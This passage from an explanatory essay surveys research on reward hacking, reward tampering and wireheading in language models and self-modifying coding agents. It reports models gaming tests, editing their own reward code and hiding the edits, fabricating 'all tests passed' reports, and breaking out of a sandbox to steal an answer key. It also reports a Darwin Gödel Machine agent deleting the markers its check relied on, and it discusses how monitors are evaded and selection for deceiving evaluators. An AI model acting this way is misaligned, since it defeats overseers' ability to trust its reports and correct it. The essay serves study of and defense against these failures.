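The training experiments are more informative, although they test reward hacking rather than wireheading. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in two grid environments where the reward a model observes can differ from a hidden score for the intended task. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit but can also earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Models of all four sizes learned to do this. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

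Completing laps would have earned about 50 in observed reward, so these models also did poorly on the reward they were trained on. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid heads for the nearest reward, and training reinforces this behavior before the model ever completes a lap.

In the other grid, Absent Supervisor, cheating does increase observed reward. A short route crosses a forbidden square, and crossing it always lowers the hidden score but lowers observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short route, and observed reward stayed well above the hidden score at every size.

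Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to get the models to explore:

- Comparing individual steps, rather than whole attempts, made no difference.
- A prompt that told the model to question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output did not stop the exploits, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

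### Getting out again

Most of these experiments set their conditions at the start of training, so they provide more evidence about avoiding a trivial solution than about leaving one. The clearest example of escape comes from Metoyer's agents without a button. When needs grew quickly, many agents in DoorKey repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. With needs growing by 1/30 per step, agents in 18 of 20 runs were still doing this at the end. The habit was bad even by the agents' own reward, because their other two needs went unmet.

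Agents in KeyCorridor started the same way. At the fastest rate of need growth, they typically peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode. But every run went on to solve the task, and by the end most agents picked up the key once or twice. Finding the goal sooner may not explain why they dropped the habit. When Metoyer started DoorKey agents in the goal room early in training, ten of 20 still developed it, compared with nine of 20 without this help.

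A learner can leave a trivial solution only if it occasionally tries something else and gets more reward for it. Metoyer's agents with the button easily tried other things because they behaved almost at random, and they sometimes reached the goal. That may be why a modest penalty was enough, though Metoyer applied it from the start and did not test whether it would help agents that had already failed.

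Africa and Ting's self-grading learners would probably be fairly easy to retrain with grades from an outside source, as long as their answers still varied in quality. The boat-racing models would be harder to retrain, because they couldn't learn even from a reward for laps until they completed part of one.

A model that almost always gives the stock answer may be the hardest to retrain by reinforcement. If it gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, only about 3% of groups of 32 solutions would contain a right answer. Even with perfect marking, every solution in the other 97% of groups would score 0, leaving no higher-scoring solution to reinforce.

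Going back to a saved copy from before the collapse is usually easier. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could pick a good stopping point by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems, for which they had real answers. They could not have used the model's own reward to pick it, because that reward was highest after the collapse.

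## Language models that can alter their reward

When developers train a language model, they usually have a separate program or a second model grade its work, for instance by running tests on code it has written. But models now do many of these tasks by operating a computer, which may give them access to the tests, the grading program or the stored score, and so let them alter their reward.

### Selection among behaviours

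As with the learners that graded themselves, training selects among behaviours within one model according to their reward. The probability that the model responds to a task in a particular way acts as that behaviour's share of the population.

In an idealised version, each behaviour's odds grow in proportion to its reward in every round of training. Suppose tampering earns 10, honest work earns 1, and the model tampers in a fraction p of its attempts. In the next round, the fraction is

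10p / (10p + 1 − p).

| Round | Attempts that tamper |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 90.9% |

Training can only reinforce behavior that the model tries, so if the model never tampers, p stays at zero even if tampering would earn a reward of a million.

Developers do not train models with exactly this rule. In one popular method, GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training reinforces each attempt according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If the model tampers with its reward in one of 32 attempts and earns 1 in each of the others, the tampered attempt lies 5.6 standard deviations above the average whether its reward is 2 or 2 million. The size of the faked reward therefore makes no difference as long as it is higher than the reward for honest work.

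Alex Mallen notes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that many methods also limit how much a single step can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. At that pace, tampering would take about 34 steps to rise from 0.1% to 50% of attempts, which is still quick in a run of a thousand steps.

A bigger obstacle is that a mostly honest model may hardly ever tamper with its reward, which leaves training little tampering to reinforce. Similarly, a collapsed model rarely gives a right answer for training to reinforce.

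How often a model tries to cheat depends a lot on the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025) that o3, an older OpenAI model, hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR suggests the rate was higher on the second set because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. Under the idealised rule, one round of training would raise a hacking rate of 30.4% to 81%, but a rate of 0.7% to only 7%.

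### From flattery to the reward code

Carson Denison and colleagues studied where the first attempts at tampering might come from in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded flattering users by echoing their political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The researchers then tested the model, without training it, in a final environment where it could see a version of its own training code and edit it to raise its reward.

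The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the edit. A control model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. If the control's true rate were above 3 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5%, so the earlier environments probably raised the rate at least 45-fold.

Generalisation produced the first tampering here, which selection cannot do. After learning to flatter and to alter checklists, the model also edited its reward at a rate of 0.14%, slightly above the starting share in the table. If Denison and colleagues had then trained the model in the last environment, with tampering worth ten times as much as honest work, the idealised rule implies that tampering would have reached 93% in four rounds.

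Training the model not to flatter reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. Adding standard training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made no significant difference. Even a large reduction may not help for long if the model later trains in an environment where it can tamper. Under the idealised rule, making tampering ten times rarer delays its spread by only one round.

The researchers deliberately made the experiment artificial. They rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its plans. Anthropic therefore made no claim about how often 2024 models would tamper with their reward in realistic conditions.

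### Hacking in real training environments

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a more realistic study, in which they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, learning to trick the reward system also led the model to deceive and sabotage, which the researchers had not trained it to do. After ordinary safety training with human feedback, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some more complex tasks.

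*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment without access to Claude or Anthropic's environments and found some of the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose clearly when models began to hack, but found no such rise in runs where models never learned to hack. This suggests that hacking caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

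*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on reward tampering. The Anthropic team trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew were hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. The model they started from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

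However, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the study, Hacker-Opus refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could overcome such refusals by telling the model it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Its misbehaviour spread from graded tasks to other graded tasks. The misbehaviour in the 2025 study seems to have spread more widely, and it is unclear why.

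Anthropic chose the worst environments it could find for this experiment, but its ordinary training had also included some faulty ones. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to review them. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including hackable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings.

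Broken tasks may be especially harmful. If a model cannot solve a task as written, honest work earns no reward, and cheating may be the only way to get any. In that case, under the idealised rule, a model that cheats even occasionally on that task would always cheat on it after a single round.

### How often current models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models have to find hidden strings by a permitted route. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or forbidden actions instead. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%.

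Anthropic found a lower rate when it used Claude agents as safety researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic descubrió que su IA Claude hizo trampa a los humanos* (2026), it flagged 39 of 1,601 sessions (2.4%) for gaming the evaluation. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score from random variation. If an agent can keep the best of several noisy scores, it can raise its reward this way without improving its work or having access to the grader.

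OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI warns that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, so such results are limited evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

These figures cannot be combined to show a trend because they cover different models and tasks and are based on different definitions of cheating. None of them measures how often a model rewrites its reward function. In the available evidence, models do this much less often than they exploit weak tests.

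### Making hacks fail

One defence is to prevent the model from reaching the grader. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the grader tests the model's code in a separate environment, so changes to the model's own environment do not carry over directly. A second model also examines code that passes the tests, and any successful hack it detects receives zero reward.

Such a judge has to catch more hacks when the honest task is harder. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure or a caught hack earns 0, and hacks always pass the tests. The average reward for hacking is then the fraction of hacks the judge misses. If honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, the judge has to catch more than 70% of hacks to make honest work more rewarding. If they succeed 5% of the time, it has to catch more than 95%.

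A judge that misses one kind of hack may also train the model to use it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested this with a very small language model in six environments, using monitors that could detect only certain hacks. Penalising detected hacks, or leaving those attempts out of training, kept detectable hacking minimal but produced high rates of undetectable hacking. The organisms that learned to stop replicating in Ofria's test environment evaded their monitor in a similar way.

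The paper's own method lets the model learn to hack but directs that learning into a separate set of weights, which the developers remove before using the model. This reduced hacking more than any other method tested, but results from a model with 135 million parameters are weak evidence of how well it would work in a much larger one.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, is meant to keep hacking from leading to other bad behaviour. During training, developers tell the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting, so that it doesn't associate hacking with breaking rules. This helped in Anthropic's 2025 study, whereas The Decoder reports that strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely. *Shallow Beliefs* found that models with inoculation prompts scored about as well on alignment as models that never learned to hack.

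How developers convey this permission matters. *Shallow Beliefs* also trained a model on synthetic documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief even when the researchers argued against it, but it still became misaligned after it learned to hack.

Inoculation does not change how much reward a hack earns, so training can still make hacking more common. Inoculation may also hide misalignment rather than remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave misalignment that appears only in response to contextual triggers, so a model might pass ordinary tests but misbehave when something in its situation resembles its training.

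### Does the network pursue reward?

A model that hacks its reward may not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes a network without automatically becoming its goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and the network usually does not receive the reward as an input. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, even if those computations have nothing to do with reward.

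*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from other researchers. An agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right, a habit that worked in training, and pursued neither the coin nor the reward.

Turner's argument also applies to wireheading. If an agent has never tampered with its reward, training has never strengthened any tendency to do so. An intelligent agent might also foresee how tampering would change it and choose not to tamper in any attempt, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent.

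This is a good objection to assuming that reinforcement learning always produces a reward-maximiser, but it doesn't establish which computations training will strengthen. The main reply is that selection favours a tendency to pursue reward if it earns more reward than the alternatives. For example, if the coin moves, an agent that always runs right will miss it, while one that works out what earns reward can follow it. A model may also start tampering with its reward without choosing to, either by accident or because it has learned milder forms of cheating.

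Whether pursuing reward actually beats a collection of habits is the crux. *Physics of RL* (2026) studies this with a toy model. Suppose a model reasons about how to get reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Its average reward is

p × (reward when it reasons this way) + (1 − p) × (reward when it doesn't).

For example, suppose attempts that use such reasoning earn a reward of 0.8, the rest earn 0.5, and p is 1%. Training initially favours the reasoning. But the model is also learning ordinary skills, and if these raise the reward of the other attempts to 0.8 while the reasoning is still rare, its advantage disappears.

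Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor reward-seeking. If reasoning about reward transfers easily between tasks but ordinary skills do not, each new kind of task reinforces that reasoning further. In the toy model, reward-seeking wins once there are enough different environments, and it takes more of them if the reasoning is rarer at the start. But the simulation assumes this advantage in transfer, and many ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer well. The post presents the model as an aid to intuition and calls for experiments to test it.

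Højmark and colleagues measured something close to reward-seeking in real models. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader preferred a particular coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies then wrote code showed which authority the model tended to follow.

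They applied this to several stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The model favored the grader more in later stages, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In honesty tests, the late version's behavior also depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task.

As a check, they used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one coding feature, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which was a weaker hacker, changed much less.

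This is good evidence that training can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader wants. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish this from seeking approval for some other purpose. A model might also want a grader's approval without wanting to replace the grader with code that always returns full marks. Hacker-Opus is stronger evidence that a model can be willing to make that kind of change, because it was willing to tamper with the reward function itself.

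### The same score from different motives

Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict which motives training will produce. They ask which cognitive patterns (computations in a network that influence what it does) lead to actions that keep those patterns in place. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) describes three broad families: fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. Fitness-seekers, which include reward-seekers and influence-seekers, want to be selected or want something closely tied to being selected.

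| Motive | What the model pursues | Why it can score well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward on the current task | Training reinforces actions that earn reward |
| Influence-seeker | Influence over what the model does in deployment | Scoring well helps it get there |
| Schemer | Long-term power for another goal | Scoring well gives it a chance to gain power later |
| Kludge | A mixture of more specific aims and habits | They happen to suit the training tasks |

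If all these motives lead to the best-scoring behaviour, they earn the same reward. The covariance between motive and fitness in Price's equation is then zero, so selection on reward does not favour any of them. Which motive the model ends up with depends on other factors, such as which appeared first and which was easiest for the network to learn.

Redwood Research suggests that reward-seekers might have an advantage over schemers because a schemer has to work out that earning reward now will serve its long-term goal. If this reasoning never changes what the schemer does during training, the network may lose it and keep only the habit of seeking reward. A kludge needs many separate habits where a reward-seeker needs one general aim, although the habits may be easier to learn.

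Real models probably combine several of these motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. A model may hack because it has learned a particular trick, because it wants reward, or to protect some other aim. Which explanation is right matters more on tasks where they predict different behaviour.

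### When the reward stops

If developers stop training a model and leave its weights fixed, a tendency to tamper remains even when it is no longer rewarded. Whether it shows depends on the situation. A kludge may keep using the tricks it learned. A reward-seeker may act as though it were still in training, or its other motives may take over once it is sure that nobody is grading it. Hacker-Opus behaved badly when there was a clear grader and well when there wasn't, so its tendency to cheat seems to have remained even when it didn't show.

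Further training with a reliable grader can reduce tampering directly only if the model still tampers during that training. If it tampers once in 100,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no examples to penalise. Rare tampering is therefore hard both to reinforce and to remove directly. Training against related behaviour may still weaken it, as when Denison and colleagues trained their model not to flatter.

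Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward on the current task should do so, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, because it would otherwise lose its chance to act later.

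Such a test selects against wireheading but may favour motives that are harder to detect. Suppose it catches nine in ten reward-seekers and one in ten influence-seekers. If the two were equally common at first, the models that passed would include nine influence-seekers for every reward-seeker. The test also works only if the model trusts the offer. If developers train against the results, a reward-seeker may learn to distrust the offer even when it is honest.

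A reward-seeker's time horizon therefore matters. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) distinguishes models that seek reward only in the current training episode from those that also seek it in future episodes or for other copies of themselves. The second kind has a reason to behave well during tests, because deployment may bring more reward later.

The first kind is more likely, according to the post, because training may involve several copies working together, with a separate reward for each, and a copy that sacrifices its own reward to help another would do worse. For reward-seekers in the near future, the post's tentative estimates are 55% for models that care only about the current episode, 25% for models that care about later reward and hide this to protect their goals, and 20% for models that care about later reward but do not hide it.

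There is weak evidence both for models that try to protect reward hacking beyond the current episode and for models that don't. Researchers trained one model to hack and then asked it to write instructions for a hacking detector. It tried to weaken the detector, even though the detector would not judge its current episode. But Hacker-Opus showed no evidence of seeking reward beyond the episode or of trying to preserve itself. If Hacker-Opus is typical, models that tamper with their reward may be quite easy to remove, as long as developers notice the tampering and don't need those models badly enough to use them anyway.

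Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant* (2026) considers whether someone outside the company that developed a model could influence it by promising to reward it later. Developers control the reward during training, but they cannot stop others from making competing offers. A model that still seeks reward after deployment might then work for someone else instead of its developers.

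A model's motives may also change without further training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says its account leaves out the effects of reflection, which might be the main source of AI motives. Models that keep memories or leave notes for other copies could pass motives on while they work. A reward-seeker might leave notes that encourage later copies to care about one another's rewards, even if training had favoured caring only about the current task. Which motives spread would then depend partly on which notes later copies read and act on.

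## AI systems that design their successors

An AI system that writes the code of the next version has much more influence over it than a model that leaves notes, which affect later copies only if they read them. The system could pass on a way of faking its score as part of the design. Whether this method spreads depends on which designs the system proposes and which of them someone decides to run.

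### A coding agent that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that works this way. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming problems.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the program around it. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the records of its attempts at test problems, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code to make a new agent. The new agent attempts ten problems, and more if it does well. The system adds the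 new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, and discards it otherwise.

Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many children are less likely to, but every agent in the archive has some chance. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second set of problems, in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version without an archive, which always built on its latest agent, did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents.

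Designing a successor is a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher score is a better designer. If they are right, an agent whose real ability declines will get fewer chances to design successors and will design them less well. The assumption fails if an agent can fake its score, because it then designs more successors without being a better designer.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

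When its input was very long, the language model in these agents sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using its tools. These inventions included reports that all the tests had passed when none had run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these reports became part of the record the agent worked from, so the agent wrongly treated its changes as tested.

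Zhang and colleagues ran the system for another 150 rounds with a score meant to fix this fault. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three programming problems, an agent could earn one point for avoiding such imitations and another for actually using tools throughout, and its score was the average across the three.

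One agent, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting a tool result from the text if no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the code that added the markers the check looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. The check could therefore no longer detect invented results.

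This is tampering with the input to a reward function, and here the reward was also the selection criterion. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the code was not hidden. But the agents could still rewrite the code that contained the markers. Eurisko had the same weakness, since its rules could change the records that determined their own scores.

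If an agent's chance of becoming a parent were exactly proportional to its score, agent 114 would have a 20% better chance than agent 96 while they had equal numbers of children. This modest advantage would shrink as agent 114 had more children. The archive keeps earlier agents, so agent 114's cheating could not remove agent 96. However, a user who picked the highest-scoring agent would pick the one that cheated, as with Nilsen's evolved networks.

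Zhang and colleagues' discussion of the hack does not cover agent 114's descendants. Removing the markers probably did little or no harm to the agent's ability to write code, so its successors could have been as capable as any others while still inventing test results. In the mutation–selection formula, the disadvantage s would be close to zero or even negative.

Sakana AI says the researchers caught the cheat because the archive records every change to every agent. Such a record is much easier to read than the weights of a trained network, but it would help less if a cheat were spread over hundreds of small changes.

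The agents also could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future agents improve that process too. An agent could then directly raise its own chance of being chosen as a parent.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. It also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants) performs. This measure should count against a good agent that designs bad successors. It would not protect against a way of faking good performance that the successors inherit, because the whole clade would then look good.

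### Judging a program by its descendants

Harris models selection acting on lines of descent like these. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend only on its own code. People cannot control what it proposes, but they decide how much computing power to give its successors. This amount is the program's fitness. People might base the decision on how well the program does a task, or on their own judgement after talking to it.

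The programs form a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier point. Harris chose a tree because a successor may have little in common with its parent, and because there are so many possible programs that arriving at the same one twice by chance is practically impossible. If a program copies itself, the copy counts as a new point on the tree.

Start with one unit of some program n, and let Zₙ(s) be the size of its line after s generations. Each generation multiplies the line by the average fitness of its current members:

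Zₙ(s + 1) = (average fitness in the line after s generations) × Zₙ(s)

The lineage exponent, gₙ, is the average growth factor per generation in the long run:

gₙ = limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s increases

This is a geometric mean, so bad generations count heavily. If a line alternately doubles and halves, it keeps returning to its original size and its exponent is 1, even though the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. For lines whose fluctuations leave the limit undefined, Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent.

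If two lines have different exponents, the one with the higher exponent eventually makes up almost the whole population, however far behind it starts. If the exponents are equal, one line may still disappear. In Harris's example, one line has a constant fitness of 1 and the other has a fitness of t/(t + 1) at step t. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

### A good program with bad successors

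Harris does not apply the lineage exponent to wireheading, but an example shows what it implies for wireheading. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.0, but all its later descendants wirehead and have a fitness of 0.1. Program B has a fitness of 0.8 and always copies itself exactly.

| Generation | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
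| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.512 | 1.9% |

Both lines shrink here, but developers could multiply all the computing power by any amount without changing either line's share. A's lineage exponent is 0.1 and B's is 0.8, yet A is the better program by any direct comparison, and its line is still ahead after one generation. Testing A more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, because A itself works properly. Developers would have to test the programs that A designs, and perhaps the programs that those design.

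In a less extreme case, a fraction m of A's offspring wirehead in each generation and the rest are like A. The working part of A's line is multiplied by 1 − m each generation, so B wins in the long run if m is more than 20%. Selection can therefore favour a program that is worse at its task but better at keeping its successors from wireheading.

Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". A less fit organism whose mutated offspring still do reasonably well can displace a very fit one whose genes almost any mutation would spoil. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

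The example assumes that wireheading lowers fitness. If developers instead allocate computing power according to a score that the programs can set themselves, up to a maximum of 1.0, A's descendants keep a fitness of 1.0. With the same programs, A's line now has the higher exponent, and B's line falls to under 10% of the population after ten generations.

### Why fitness can fall to zero

Without mutation, selection raises the average fitness of a population in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its average, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. This increase is the selection term in Price's equation, with fitness itself as the characteristic. When programs design their successors, the other term, the difference between parents and offspring, can be large and either positive or negative, so average fitness can fall despite selection.

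Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches. Each program proposes a single successor, and fitness might halve with each generation, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and so on towards zero. Selection cannot prevent the decline because each generation contains only one kind of program. Fitness could decline in this way if every program wireheaded a little more thoroughly than its parent.

Harris finds it counterintuitive that an intelligent program would design a successor worse than itself, but points out that a temporary drop in performance might be a necessary step towards later success. The lineage of the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent included two such drops. A program might also design a worse successor by mistake, for instance by making it clever enough to find a way of wireheading that the program itself had missed.

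A partial safeguard is to give every program at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Harris calls this η-preservation and shows that it sets a lower bound on long-run growth. If f* is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach or approach, the geometric mean of the population's average fitness eventually stays at or above about ηf*. With η at 10%, this bound is only a tenth of f*, and the average fitness can fluctuate indefinitely.

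### What locking adds

A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Harris proves that under this condition, if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to f* and almost all programs end up with fitness close to f*.

Suppose that 1% of program A's offspring are locked copies and the rest wirehead as before. The locked copies start at 0.01 and stay there, because their fitness is 1.0. B's line still shrinks by a fifth each generation and falls below 0.01 after 21 generations. After 40 generations, A's locked copies make up about 99% of the population. A's tendency to design wireheaders no longer matters much, because the locked copies don't design anything new.

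The general proof uses the same idea. If η is 10% and f* is 1, the group of all locked programs with a fitness above 0.95 grows by a factor of more than 0.95 per generation. The remaining programs grow by a factor of at most 0.95. Those with a fitness of 0.95 or less cannot exceed that factor, and unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most 0.9. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any fitness threshold closer to 1.

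Developers do something similar when they save old versions of a model that they can return to. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also keeps working agents available after their successors fail. In a competitive market, though, a saved version may lose fitness, because customers may stop paying for it once rivals improve. Harris's model leaves this out by giving each program a fixed fitness.

Locking also preserves whichever design has the highest fitness, whether or not its score is genuine. If a faked score brings the most computing power, the population will converge on locked copies of the systems that fake it most successfully. So locking can prevent wireheading from spreading through careless design, but it makes the problem worse if the selection criterion favors wireheading.

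The result also depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, a new program may be so successful that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless. If this keeps happening, programs with very low fitness can repeatedly make up a fraction of the population close to 1 − η. Real computing power is limited, but a developer who allocated it in proportion to an uncapped score might see a similar effect for a while.

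### Deception that adds to fitness

Harris also considers a case in which programs can gain computing power by misleading the people who evaluate them. He writes fitness as a sum,

f = f_C + f_D

where f_C is what a program earns through real capability and f_D is what it earns through deception. He assumes that successors inherit the two independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors.

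With locking and limited fitness, the population's total fitness approaches its maximum. It can reach that maximum only if capability and deception are both as high as possible, so selection favours both. Suppose capability can contribute up to 0.8 and deception up to 0.2. The best honest program then has a fitness of 0.8, while an equally capable and fully deceptive one has 1.0. If their lines start at the same size and copy exactly, after ten generations the honest line is about 11% as large as the deceptive one.

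The evaluators get very capable programs along with some misleading claims about them, so the deception may be hard to notice. A program that only deceives has a fitness of 0.2 and soon disappears.

Harris tentatively recommends basing fitness on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than on human judgement. He accepts that programs may still hack these measures, but expects that using them would remove the selection for deceiving people in particular. Agent 114, which got a perfect score from an automatic check, is a good example of the remaining problem. This problem may still be preferable to selection for deceiving people, because a program that has evolved to defeat one automatic check has not necessarily become good at misleading the people who inspect it afterwards.

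Even genuine fitness may not guarantee good results. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with fitness and is bounded above and below, the population's expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness at the highest fitness. But if a single very unfit program could cause a catastrophe, the rarity of such programs might not be enough to make the population safe.

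Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or adapt their designs to what other programs and people are doing. They also cannot merge code from different lines. These omissions could lead the model to understate or overstate how well wireheading survives. A program that plans ahead might design successors that hide their wireheading until they have secured their own computing power. But developers can change the fitness function once they notice a fake. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could move the markers into code that the agents cannot edit.

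### Natural selection or domestication?

In Harris's model, people always decide which programs to run. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will weaken this control. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it.

Hendrycks begins with three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI systems. Companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. They will choose the most effective agents, which he expects to deceive, seek power and have few moral constraints.

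Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, the result depends on who controls reproduction. Wild animals become selfish because selfishness helps them leave offspring, whereas domesticated animals acquire the traits their breeders prefer. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because developers decide which ones to build, keep and release.

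Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect AI systems to be selfish by default while people choose the selection criteria.

They also doubt that market competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, thanks to regulation, better engineering and passengers who care about safety. An airline that neglects safety can lose its customers. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy.

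Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than aviation, so regulators cannot easily list all the ways it might fail, and that even its developers do not fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing any genetics, although some of their crops, such as certain potatoes, were unexpectedly poisonous.

The aviation example seems weakest for faked results. A plane crash is public and very hard to fake, but when an AI system tells a customer that all the tests passed, the customer may never learn that no tests were run.

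### Idle wireheaders and pleasing ones

An idle wireheader does badly on either account. If Hendrycks is right, a company that runs idle agents will lose business to companies whose agents work. If Boudry and Friederich are right, developers will stop using such agents. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects any learned system that doesn't do what people want to be "severely unfit and soon die out". New idle wireheaders might still appear whenever a program designs a faulty successor, but each would leave few successors or none.

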